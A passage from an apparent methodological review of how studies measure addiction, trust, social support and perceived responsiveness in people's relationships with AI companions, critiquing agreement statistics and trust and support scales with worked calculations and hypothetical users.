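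Mood modification was the most common sign of addiction in every role. The paper's definition includes turning to the companion for comfort, so it overlaps heavily with support. Someone who calls a friend after a bad day is also trying to change their mood. Mood modification alone is therefore a poor sign of addiction, and the 38% figure for romantic partners does not mean that 38% of these relationships are addictive.

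A post could be counted as showing signs of addiction on little evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a user wrote that after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, they were blushing and too distracted to work. This counts as two signs of addiction, mood modification and preoccupation, although the post describes a single moment. The model produced 10,852 statements of harm from the 8,207 interactions, more than one each on average, which suggests that it tended to find whatever it was prompted to look for.

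Life disruption was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with more intimate roles. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that practical, helpful companions carry their own risks. They could be right, but the difference may also come from what users write about. People who use a chatbot as a coach write about their goals, work and relationships, and harm to any of these counts as life disruption, so the model has more opportunities to detect it in their posts.

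For the addiction signs, the model's accuracy was .80 on 40 interactions, and the annotators' kappa for harms and addiction signs together was .77. The unit is again the interaction, so one unhappy user who posts often can be counted many times. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they inferred the signs from posts and did not diagnose anyone. With questionnaires on dependence, all users at least answer the same questions, even those with nothing dramatic to report.

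These percentages describe how the dimensions are distributed among stories that Reddit users chose to tell, so self-selection affects all of them. As the researchers acknowledge, people who join a companion forum and write about an exchange there are likely to be more involved than other users, and more likely to have had a very good or very bad experience. For comparison, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection.

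### Do ordinary readers see the same dimensions?

Agarwal's six annotators were highly educated and had all used chatbots. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) recruited a much larger and more varied group of 543 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. They labelled 6,000 English comments for the ten dimensions, with 2,000 comments each from YouTube, Reddit and Instagram. Each person labelled 50 comments, and 28,775 annotations remained after quality checks.

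Knowledge was the most common label, appearing in 38.2% of annotations, followed by support (28.4%) and similarity (25.7%). Trust, power and romance were rare. Annotators often applied certain labels together, especially identity with similarity, trust with support, and power with conflict.

The paper reports two measures of agreement between annotators, and they differ widely. One table gives kappa averaged over pairs of annotators, which is .71 for trust and .90 for romance. A table in the appendix gives Krippendorff's alpha for the same labels, which is .02 to .06 for trust and .12 to .18 for romance, depending on the platform. Annotators therefore agreed about romance nearly always according to the first table, but barely at all according to the second.

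For example, suppose two raters each apply the label "romance" to 50 of 1,000 comments at random, without reading them. On average, both will label the same 2.5 comments and neither will label 902.5, so they will agree on 905 comments, or 90.5%. Almost all of this agreement comes from comments that neither rater labelled.

Kappa removes this effect by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

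κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (.905 − .905) / (1 − .905) = 0

Krippendorff's alpha, which has nothing to do with the coefficient alpha used for questionnaires, applies the same correction to disagreement. It also works when there are many raters and each labels only some of the texts:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − (.095 / .095) = 0

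So both statistics should detect the two random raters, and a correctly calculated kappa should be close to alpha. The table below compares the two statistics for all ten dimensions and for "other", which annotators could choose when they saw something not on the list. It also gives the AUC of Choi's LSTM classifiers.

| Label | Krippendorff's alpha, range over three platforms | Average pairwise "kappa" | AUC of LSTM classifier |
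|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | .32 to .44 | .68 | .86 |
| Knowledge | .27 to .30 | .34 | .82 |
| Fun | .26 to .30 | .69 | .94 |
| Support | .20 to .26 | .42 | .83 |
| Status | .12 to .17 | .55 | .86 |
| Romance | .12 to .18 | .90 | .98 |
| Similarity | .12 to .15 | .35 | .80 |
| Identity | .07 to .09 | .49 | .75 |
| Power | .04 to .08 | .79 | .82 |
| Trust | .02 to .06 | .71 | .77 |
| Other | −.01 to .02 | .98 | – |

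The alpha column deserves more weight than the pairwise figures, most clearly because of the last row. Annotators used "other" for emotions, sarcasm and comments they could not make sense of. Their pairwise agreement on this vague label is almost perfect, which is hard to believe, and alpha is about zero. The pairwise figures are also lowest for knowledge, similarity and support, the three most common labels, and tend to be high for rare ones, as we would expect if rarity was inflating them.

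The pairwise figures can't be raw agreement. The figure for knowledge is only .34, whereas two raters who apply a label at random and equally often agree at least half the time. One possible cause is the treatment of pairs in which neither annotator used a label. Kappa is undefined for these pairs because it works out to zero divided by zero. A program that counted them as perfect agreement would raise the average most for the rarest labels. The paper does not explain how these pairs were handled.

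Cercas Curry and colleagues prefer the pairwise figures because they expect people with different backgrounds to read the same comment differently, and do not want to treat this as error. In their example, male annotators labelled an Instagram comment romance and fun, while female annotators labelled it status, similarity and fun. This is a reasonable argument for comparing pairs of annotators, but it does not explain a figure of .98 for "other".

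Differences between groups do not seem to cause most of the disagreement, since annotators agree little more when they come from the same group. For trust, Krippendorff's alpha is .03 to .06 among women and .00 to .07 among men. For support, it is .21 to .26 among women and .17 to .24 among men. The disagreement might still reflect stable personal views. Each annotator saw three comments twice, which could help separate stable views from careless answers, but the researchers used the repeats to screen annotators and report no consistency figures for the dimensions.

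We can convert alpha into the chance that a second annotator will apply a label to a comment that a first annotator has given it. If annotators apply the label at rate p, that chance is about p + α(1 − p). For support, with a rate of 28.4% and an alpha of about .23, it is 45%. If trust had a rate of 5% and an alpha of .05, it would be only about 10%.

When a label is rare, a few unusual judgments can change alpha a lot, so the low values for trust and romance are less precise than those for support. But the values for trust are close to zero on all three platforms, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

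The difference between Agarwal's .78 and these figures could come from the texts and the annotators rather than from a mistake by either team. A comment under a stranger's video often expresses no relationship, while a passage about an AI boyfriend usually does. Agarwal's annotators were also a smaller and more uniform group. Still, their kappa came from 40 passages and one pooled calculation, so it is poor evidence that readers can recognise trust in particular. A newer language model would probably imitate human labels better than LLaMA-3.3, but researchers would still have to decide which labels it should imitate when readers disagree.

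### Comparing motives, descriptions and chats

Even if readers agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong about how the writer sees the bond. The Character.AI study allows a partial check because it has both the users' own accounts and some of their chats. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) revised the study as *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The revision changed the number of users who donated chats from 244 to 237, though Stanford's (2026) news report on the journal article still gave 244. The 237 donors supplied 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages.

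The researchers sorted chatbot use into companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity rather than the ten dimensions. They relied on users' main reason for using chatbots, their descriptions of the relationship and their donated chats.

For companionship, the kappa between users' stated motives and their descriptions is only about .15. Zhang and colleagues do not report this figure, but it can be calculated from their percentages. Companionship was the main reason for 11.8% of users, and 46.8% of the others still used companionship words in their descriptions. Since 51.0% of all users used such words, about 82% of those who named companionship must have done so. The two measures therefore agree for about 57% of users, compared with 49% expected by chance.

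Much of this gap comes from the form of the questions. Users could name only one main reason but could describe the relationship in several ways, and 41.4% gave descriptions that fitted more than one category. Even if everyone who named companionship as their main reason had also used companionship words in their description, kappa would have been at most .23. The first question measures whether companionship is the main purpose, while the second measures whether it is present at all.

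The wording of the questions also matters. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the survey asked people to describe the relationship "in a few keywords (e.g., friend, system, partner, tool)". This probably raised the count of companionship, because "friend" and "partner" are companionship words and a hurried respondent could simply copy one. The corresponding option in the question about motives may have lowered the count. It described chatbots as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value", and some people who talk to a chatbot boyfriend every night might not recognise themselves in that phrase.

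Two of the chat results in Zhang and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. The paper reports that 92.9% of all donors had a companionship conversation, but only 47.8% of donors whose main reason for using the chatbot was something else. Both figures could be right only if at least 86% of donors had named companionship as their main reason. In the full sample 11.8% did, and the supplement shows no link between naming companionship and donating chats. At least one figure must therefore be wrong or mean something other than what the text states. Until the researchers clear this up, neither is a safe basis for estimating how well the chats match what users say about themselves.

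The donors were also atypical users, more likely to be single and more willing to disclose personal matters. According to the supplement's text, they also used chatbots more intensively, but the regression table beside it shows that intensive users were less likely to donate.

Romance is the clearest example of how what users write can differ from how they see the chatbot. In their descriptions, 11.8% of users called the chatbot something like a partner, boyfriend or lover. In the donated chats, 68.0% of sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play. The first figure counts people and the second counts sessions, so a few prolific users could account for part of the difference. But among donors who said they used chatbots mainly for entertainment, 78.85% had romantic exchanges in their chats. Many of them were probably writing love stories, but a program that labelled their chats with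 the ten dimensions would still record romance.

Support has the same problem. The topic "emotional and social support" appeared in 80.3% of sessions. In one of the supplement's three examples, a user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy and play a part in an ongoing conflict. This looks like a scene from a fantasy story. The user may have found it comforting, but we can't tell from the text alone.

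Annotators readily confirmed the model's work on the chats, with a kappa of .95 for its two-sentence summaries of sessions and .84 for the categories it assigned to them. They judged whether the model had described the content correctly, but a correct description of a love scene doesn't show whether the user was in love.

The choice of measure also affected the study's conclusions about well-being. None of the three measures showed that companionship use made up for having few close friends and relatives. The study found that companionship use was more strongly linked to lower well-being among users who disclosed more to their chatbots, but only when it measured companionship use with the question about motives. The estimated effect was −0.38 with that question and −0.11, which was not statistically significant, with the descriptions. With the chats, the statistical model failed to produce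 an estimate.

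## Trust as reliability and trust as goodwill

People use the word "trust" for both an expectation of reliability and an expectation of goodwill. Someone who trusts a satnav expects correct directions, while someone who trusts a friend expects honesty and care, even if they know the friend is bad at directions. Deri and colleagues define trust as a willingness to let one's own fortunes depend on the other party, which covers both cases because it leaves out the reason for depending. This ambiguity may help explain why readers agreed so little about which online comments expressed trust.

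Both expectations can apply to an AI companion. A user might ask it whether a painkiller is safe with alcohol, then confess to an affair. The user needs accuracy in the first case and something more like loyalty in the second. Hudon and colleagues note that trust can matter both to a patient's emotional relationship with a chatbot and to how the patient judges its information. A single trust score that mixes reliability and goodwill is hard to interpret.

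### Items for machines and items for people

In 2000, Jian and colleagues published a widely used scale of trust in automated systems. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of household and social robots, adapted four of the scale's items. People rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that the robot system "is reliable", that it "is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms", that they can trust it and that they have confidence in it. Someone could give every item the top rating without believing that the robot cares about anyone.

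Scales for human partners measure more than reliability. In 1985 Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described three stages of trust in couples. *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance* (Niu, She and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as predictability, dependability and faith. Only predictability applies easily to a machine. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring in new situations.

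Johnson-George and Swap's 1982 interpersonal scale has more specific items about confiding in a particular person. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, reworded some of them for chatbots. Users rate whether the AI "would not think my concerns were silly", whether it "would not criticize me in front of other people" and whether they could confide in it without it discussing their concerns with others.

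The last item means something different when the partner is a chatbot. A friend who keeps a secret chooses not to gossip, but a chatbot usually has nobody to gossip with, though the company behind it may store the conversation. A user who agrees with the item may think that the chatbot is loyal, that it doesn't know anyone they know, or that the company's privacy policy protects them.

The scale for machines isn't purely about reliability either. Jian's original version also has items on whether the system is deceptive or underhanded, which concern intentions. In Sun and colleagues' survey, such items formed a separate factor, which they called perceived risk.

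Some researchers would drop goodwill from measures of trust. *Mortal vs. Machine* proposes a scale for comparing trust in humans and robots that covers only ability and shared values. It leaves out benevolence because current robots "cannot manifest genuine goodwill" and because existing benevolence items have a high dropout rate. The first reason holds if the aim is to decide whether a robot deserves trust. It doesn't apply to perceived bonds, because users can believe in goodwill that isn't there, and that belief is what the researcher wants to measure. The dropout is a practical problem, which some scales handle by letting people decline an item.

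### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) covers both kinds of trust and can be used to rate humans as well as robots. In Ullman and Malle's (2019) version, people rate how well each of 16 words or phrases describes the partner, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very").

| Broad factor | Subscale | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | .92 |
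| Capacity trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | .92 |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | .81 |
| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | .79 |

None of the 16 items covers whether the partner cares about the rater. This version therefore measures honesty, which is only half of what people usually mean by goodwill.

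*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how the scale's developers started with two kinds of trust. They asked people to place 62 words on a scale from "capacity trust" to "personal trust", and were surprised when the ratings suggested four groups. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into between two and six unlabelled groups of their own. 74% made at least four groups, and common names for the groups included "caring" and "kind". The second version of the MDMT, which is the better choice for AI companions, therefore adds a Benevolent subscale, renames Capable and Sincere as Competent and Transparent, and has 20 items.

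Sorting words shows how people understand the words, which may differ from how they judge a partner. When people rate an actual robot or person, the subscales often correlate above .50, and a statistical method similar to exploratory factor analysis usually yields only two factors. The evidence is therefore stronger for separating capacity trust from moral trust than for separating four or five kinds of trust.

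Malle and Ullman reply that two things can be closely correlated and still be different, so a better test is whether each subscale responds to information about the quality it measures. In Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed the Benevolent scores more than it changed scores on the other subscales. It also changed the Benevolent scores more than information about reliability or sincerity did. This is better evidence than the sorting, because people were judging an agent rather than a list of words.

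The scale's developers acknowledge that its validation is incomplete. *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), the scale's entry in the Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Scale Database, found no test of factor structure or validity in the paper on the second version, and notes that much of the detail is in the dissertation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the scale comes from online word-sorting and may not work in real encounters with robots. It also notes that 76.5% of one validation sample described themselves as non-Hispanic white or Euro-American.

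A long scale may not be worth the effort if researchers only want to know whether trust has gone up or down. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared the MDMT with an automation scale and a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. Unlike the other two, the MDMT can show which kind of trust changed.

People can also answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, for example if they find it absurd to call a machine principled. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust your trust measure?*, offered similar options with several trust questionnaires. People used them most for items about the social side of trust, and their views on whether an item applied to robots in general varied with the situation. Group averages did not differ significantly with and without the options, but an individual's score can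 still be misleading because the MDMT treats "Does Not Fit" as a missing answer and averages the rest.

### What one average hides

Nadia, a hypothetical user, has talked to the same AI companion every evening for a year. It forgets her sister's name and once told her the wrong dose of a cough medicine. She rates it 1 on each of the four Capable items and 2 on "reliable", "predictable" and "consistent". But it is there whenever she can't sleep, so she rates it 6 on "someone you can count on". She also thinks it is honest with her and means well, so she rates it 6 on all eight moral items.

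Omar, also invented, uses a general assistant for work and finds it excellent, but he suspects that it flatters him to keep him subscribed.

| Score (0 to 7) | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 3 | 6 |
| Capable | 1 | 6 |
| Ethical | 6 | 2 |
| Sincere | 6 | 2 |
| **Capacity trust** | **2** | **6** |
| **Moral trust** | **6** | **2** |
| **Average of all 16 items** | **4** | **4** |

A researcher who reported only the overall average would conclude that Nadia and Omar trust their chatbots to the same moderate degree. But Omar is more likely to act on a wrong answer, and Nadia is more likely to reveal something she later regrets. A warning that chatbots make factual mistakes might help Omar, but Nadia already knows that they do.

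Even Nadia's Reliable score of 3 obscures a difference, because it combines low ratings for consistency with a high rating for being there when she needs it. Constant availability may be the most important kind of reliability for users of AI companions, but people designing a scale for automation have little reason to ask about it.

Suppose a third user, Petra, thinks moral words make no sense for software. She marks seven of the eight moral items "Does Not Fit" but decides that "respectable" just about applies and gives it a 6. Her moral trust score is then 6, the same as Nadia's, although it comes from one word. Researchers who use the MDMT with chatbots should therefore report how often people chose "Does Not Fit", and for which items.

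### How often researchers use a validated scale

Many studies of trust don't use an established instrument. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review of research on human-robot interaction, found that 26.5% of the articles used custom questions, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", and 20.6% used validated tools. The articles included other reviews and case studies, so the share using validated tools would be higher among studies that measured trust.

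Two studies that use the same validated tool may still measure different things, because researchers often take only part of it. *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* (2025) used the eight capacity items of the MDMT to measure "cognitive trust" and left out the moral items. It measured "emotional trust" by having participants rate how well words such as "safe", "comfortable" and "content" fitted the partner. These words describe how people feel with an agent, and people can feel comfortable with one without believing that it is honest or cares about them. Labels such as "emotional trust" and "affective trust" can therefore refer to comfort in one study, closeness in another and perceived goodwill in a third.

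### Trust in chatbots since 2025

The scale by Sun and colleagues is the most thorough recent attempt to cover both kinds of trust. They started with 72 items from existing scales and interviews, and reduced them to 22 after surveying 1,546 people in China and the United States. They then tested the structure on another 1,426 people, and the four-factor model fitted well (CFI = .956, RMSEA = .055).

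One factor, competence trust, has items such as "The AI is reliable" (alpha .86). Another, "benevolence and integrity", includes the items about confiding (alpha .81). The third, affective trust (alpha .94), includes "AI is my close friend" and "I feel that the AI is a part of me", which describe closeness more than trust. It also includes "My needs and desires are very important to AI", which is about goodwill, so items about goodwill appear in two factors. The fourth factor is perceived risk.

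Competence trust correlated at .66 with benevolence and integrity, and at .59 with affective trust. These correlations are strong, but many people could still score high on one kind of trust and low on another.

The scale's reliability figures need some care. Sun and colleagues report an omega of .969 for benevolence and integrity, far above its alpha. Omega can be calculated from the five published loadings, which add up to 3.38, and from the variation in the items that the factor leaves unexplained, which adds up to 2.69:

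ω = 3.38² / (3.38² + 2.69) = 11.4 / 14.1 = .81

This matches the alpha and is still good, but it is a long way from .969.

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, found much less separation. They surveyed 1,000 Americans, of whom 521 had used a language model, and developed a six-item scale with two factors, "closeness" (alpha .89) and "reliance" (alpha .78). When they tested this structure on half of the users, the factors correlated at .94, above the .85 limit they had cited for treating factors as distinct. They kept both, partly because past research had separated emotional from rational trust and partly because only reliance correlated with cognitive flexibility, though at just .07.

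The items probably explain much of this result. One of the three closeness items is "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts", which has little to do with emotional trust. One of the reliance items is "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people", which could refer to either kind. The .94 therefore shows that these items fail to separate the two kinds of trust, but users may still distinguish them.

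Another scale separates "human-like trust" from "functionality trust". *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) words one human-like item as AI "cares about our well-being" and one functionality item as AI "works well to do what I ask it to do". *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether to divide human-like trust into benevolence and integrity. The two correlated at .966, meaning that people who thought an AI cared also tended to think it was honest, so the researchers merged them. Alpha was .94 for human-like trust and .95 for functionality trust. The two-factor model at first fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of .106, which improved to .076 only after the researchers allowed the errors of two items to correlate.

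Studies of chatbots for emotional support often measure trust with a single score. *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (Wu, Liew and Dorahy, 2025) surveyed 239 American adults who had never used AI for counselling. They read a short article about it and then answered 12 trust items (alpha .94). Their answers describe what they expected of a service, since they had no bond with it yet. *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use* (2026) used five items on the credibility, accuracy and reliability of AI mental health services (alpha .88), all qualities a service can have without goodwill towards the user.

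Niu and colleagues asked 134 young people to rate potential romantic partners after watching 30-second videos of three AI-generated characters and one real person. The three trust items covered believing what the character says, finding the character trustworthy and being able to build mutual trust. Participants trusted the real person more than any of the AI characters. But participants didn't talk with any of the four, so the result reflects first impressions and doesn't show how much people trust a companion they have known for months.

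Longer contact doesn't necessarily raise a general trust score. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 people chatted with a friendly AI for five days and also completed a journaling condition. Trust in chatbots was almost the same after both (3.30 and 3.25), but ratings of the technology's empathy were much higher after the chats (67.8 compared with 51.6). People may come to see a chatbot as more understanding without finding it more trustworthy. The trust measure may also have mostly measured reliability, which friendly conversation gives people little reason to reconsider.

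An experiment on language models supports the second explanation. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied how competent and how warm a model seemed. Raising competence from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by 2.31 points, while raising warmth from lowest to highest increased it by only 0.60. When researchers ask only how much people trust a chatbot, the answers may mainly reflect how well people think it works.

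Of these recent studies, only the survey by Manoli and colleagues measured the two kinds of trust separately among people who already used a companion app. On average, Replika users rated affective trust higher than cognitive trust, while ChatGPT users rated it slightly lower. We would expect this pattern if companion users resembled Nadia and assistant users resembled Omar. But we can't tell from averages how many users resemble either one, and affective trust is not quite the same as a belief in goodwill.

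*CompanionSim* (2026) also measured affective and cognitive trust separately, but in a broader sample from several countries. Companionship behaviour by the chatbot slightly lowered both, with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04, so separating the two made almost no difference to the result here.

Sun and colleagues looked for people like Nadia more directly, by sorting users into groups with similar scores. None of the six groups they found combined high goodwill with low competence. More than half of the users (53.7%) were high on all three kinds of trust and low on perceived risk. People who used AI more for emotional support were more likely to be in this group. Another 6.0% of users resembled a milder version of Omar, with confidence in the AI's competence and integrity but little affective trust.

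So Nadia's combination may be rare among users in general. But the survey wasn't limited to companion users, and a small group of people like her could easily go unnoticed in the overall results. The link with emotional support also comes partly from the questionnaire itself, because the affective items include "I like using AI for chatting to relax".

### Stated trust and what people do

People who say they trust a chatbot may not act on that trust, and few studies measure whether they do. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviewed research on whether robots and virtual characters that look almost human lose people's trust. It found 46 studies that relied entirely on self-reports and only seven that measured behaviour. In five of those seven, participants responded to hypothetical scenarios or static pictures. In the other two, they played a collaborative game with the agent.

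Following advice is the most obvious behaviour to measure. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted a family member's memory, and participants had to decide which to believe. Those who followed the robot rated it higher on the MDMT than those who believed the person, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can also follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as because it seems safer. And this kind of decision mainly measures capacity trust, since someone can think a robot means well but has the facts wrong.

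*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with donations. In the study, 360 people each chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. They then divided a virtual €10 between that charity and one they already preferred. People who trusted the chatbot more gave more to the fictional charity. Yet people also tended to give it more after chatting with the pessimistic versions, which they trusted less.

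Both findings can be true because a gloomy message may lower trust in the messenger while making people feel worse about the animals, and the second effect can outweigh the first. A chatbot can therefore influence even users who score low on trust in it.

Intentions are easier to measure than behaviour but are weaker evidence. In the counselling survey by Wu and colleagues, trust correlated at .77 with willingness to try the service. Part of this correlation probably comes from overlap between the questions, since someone who agrees that AI is "competent and effective in providing mental support" has already given a good reason for trying it.

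Economists often measure trust with a game. One player receives some money and decides how much to send to another. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The sender relies on the second player's goodwill, because that player gives up money by returning any. A chatbot has no use for money, so a user who sends it everything may expect it to follow a rule about sharing rather than to show goodwill. The game also usually pairs anonymous strangers for a single round, which makes it a poor model of a long relationship.

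Disclosing secrets is closer to what people do with companions. Manoli and colleagues' item about admitting one's worst mistakes measures willingness to disclose, and researchers could compare the answers with what users reveal in donated chats. But disclosure is not a pure measure of trust in goodwill either. Niu and colleagues cite research in which users trusted AI because it was private, always available and nonjudgmental. A person may confide in a chatbot as others do in a diary, without believing that the chatbot cares about them.

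Users may also trust the character they talk to but not the company that runs it. Sun and colleagues found a small group (3.7%) with high trust of every kind and high perceived risk. People who used AI more for emotional support were more likely to be in this group. The researchers suggest that such users may trust the support an AI gives them but distrust the commercial motives behind it. If a questionnaire item refers only to "the AI", each user has to decide whether it means the character or the company.

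## Social support and companionship

A user who confides in a chatbot usually hopes to get something back, such as advice, comfort or company. Psychologists who study support between people separate three things that are easy to confuse:

- Received support is the help a person has actually had, usually measured by how often others gave it.
- Perceived support is the belief that help would be available if it were needed.
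- Perceived responsiveness is the sense that a partner understands, values and cares about you.

One widely used questionnaire on perceived support includes the item "I can count on my friends when things go wrong", quoted in *Serial mediation pathways linking attachment security to loneliness*. People can agree with this even if they haven't asked a friend for anything in years. *Relationship Between Perceived and Received Social Support in Family Caregivers* (Gutiérrez-Sánchez, López-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies of 2,142 caregivers and found a correlation of .43 between received and perceived support, so each accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. *The associations of use of social network sites with perceived social support* cites a lower correlation of .35 from an earlier review.

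Asking users whether they believe a chatbot would be available in a crisis would reveal little about the bond, since a chatbot answers at any hour and almost any user could agree. The belief can also be wrong. *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users were upset when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed access to GPT-4o, which they found more human.

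A chatbot can give advice, comfort and company through conversation alone. If it can use a web browser, it can also do small tasks for its user, such as filling in a form. But it can't look after a sick child or lend its user money. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, adds that chatbots cannot share activities or take on long-term obligations as friends and relatives do.

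### Support scales reworded for chatbots

Researchers measuring support from AI often start with the Online Social Support Scale, which covers emotional support (including esteem), companionship, information and practical ("instrumental") help from other people. The original version asks people to rate how often 40 things happened to them online over the past two months. *From lonely to addicted* quotes one of these items, "People show that they care about me online".

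Hu adapted a 20-item Chinese version for students who used AI chat tools. The item "People online show concern for me" became "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for." This changed the source of support and also shifted the item from other people's behavior to the user's feelings. Students still rated how often they had each experience in the past two months, so despite the name "perceived support", their answers describe past experiences rather than help they expect to be available.

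The reworded scale's four-factor model fitted well (CFI = .943, RMSEA = .040), and the total score's reliability (alpha) was .93 or .94 in each of three surveys. Hu warns that these results do not show what the scale measures, and that the score may overlap with dependence on AI, emotional attachment to AI or heavy use.

Hu surveyed 1,200 students three times in one semester. Students who reported more support from AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third, after adjusting for earlier loneliness and other factors. But AI support also predicted more anxiety about social interaction in the next survey, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The link between AI support and lower loneliness appeared only among students who already had good support from people.

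These findings need confirmation. Hu recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in, so the significance tests may overstate the strength of the evidence. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile, because average scores were almost the same in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), yet the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

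Wang-Sun and colleagues adapted the same scale for 1,090 AI users in China. An exploratory factor analysis left 26 items on the four expected factors:

| Kind of support | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and esteem | 8 | .90 |
| Companionship | 6 | .86 |
| Informational | 6 | .83 |
| Instrumental | 6 | .86 |

The researchers did not test this structure on new respondents. The paper also does not include the items, so readers can't see what "instrumental support" from an AI meant to respondents.

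Wang-Sun and colleagues then sorted users with similar scores into five groups. The largest group, of 378 people, scored about one standard deviation above average on both emotional support and companionship. But a group of 174 users scored above average on companionship (0.45) and below average on emotional support (−0.51). These users seem to find an AI good company but not much of a comfort, which is a reason to keep the two scores separate.

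The group highest on emotional support and companionship had the lowest average well-being (1.73, compared with 3.60 among people who got little support of any kind from AI). Wang-Sun and colleagues note that this fits the idea that people turn to AI when they lack human support. However, the same group reported the least need for support (1.55 compared with 3.08), which is the opposite of what that idea predicts. The five groups rank in the same order on well-being, need for support, seeking support and receiving it, so the differences may reflect something more general, such as a habit of choosing high or low answers.

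Narrower scales can still mix kinds of support. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* measures emotional support from AI with a scale whose alpha is .93. One sample item is about encouragement, but another is about whether the assistant "shares personalized examples to offer a different perspective", which is closer to advice.

### Feeling understood

Perceived responsiveness may suit chatbots better than social support does, because it requires no practical help. The standard measure for couples, the Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale, has 12 items. *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* combines the items, such as "My partner truly listens to me", into a single score with an alpha of .93. *Evaluating an AI-Enabled Mobile Mental Health Monitoring Tool Among Family Caregivers* uses the scale for relatives with cancer and divides it into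 seven items on understanding and five on validation.

One of the understanding items is "My loved one gets the facts right about me". Getting the facts right is a sign of attention in a husband, but with a chatbot the item may mainly test the memory feature. A software update could therefore raise the score without changing how valued the user feels.

Shorter measures avoid that problem by covering only the feeling. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people rated supportive replies to verbal harassment on three items: "I feel heard," "I feel listened to," and "I feel understood." Alpha was .96, which with three items requires an average correlation of about .89 between them. The items are close to being one question repeated three times, so the score is very consistent but narrow.

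Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva tested whether responsiveness explains why people feel close to a chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, describes their two experiments. In one, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be warm, factual or neither. The warm version produced more closeness than the other two, which produced about the same amount.

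In the other experiment, a chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or personal ones. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, which led them to see the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. The researchers controlled the questions and the chatbot's style, but not how responsive each person found it, so the evidence that perceived responsiveness caused closeness is weaker.

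People may also judge a reply differently when they are not the one receiving it, and can apparently recognise a caring reply without feeling cared for by the AI that wrote it. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, onlookers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of crisis-line workers (3.91 compared with 3.41) and more responsive, even when the replies were labelled as AI or human. However, Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans did only when people thought it was human.

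People in established relationships can report only modestly less intimacy with AI partners than with human ones. Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation of Intimacy*, gave the same eight intimacy items to 50 people with an AI companion, 50 with a long-distance partner and 50 with a partner nearby. The items cover the partner's empathic responses and both partners' disclosures. Average intimacy was 5.70 out of 7 for AI companions, 6.16 for long-distance partners and 6.18 for partners nearby.

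All three averages are high partly because Masterson and colleagues admitted only people whose relationship already involved "vulnerability and empathy", so the results don't describe chatbot users in general. The paper also reports a single alpha, .92, which doesn't show whether the items work equally well for AI. An item about a partner's disclosures is especially worrying because a chatbot has no private life to disclose.

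### The Machine Companionship Scale

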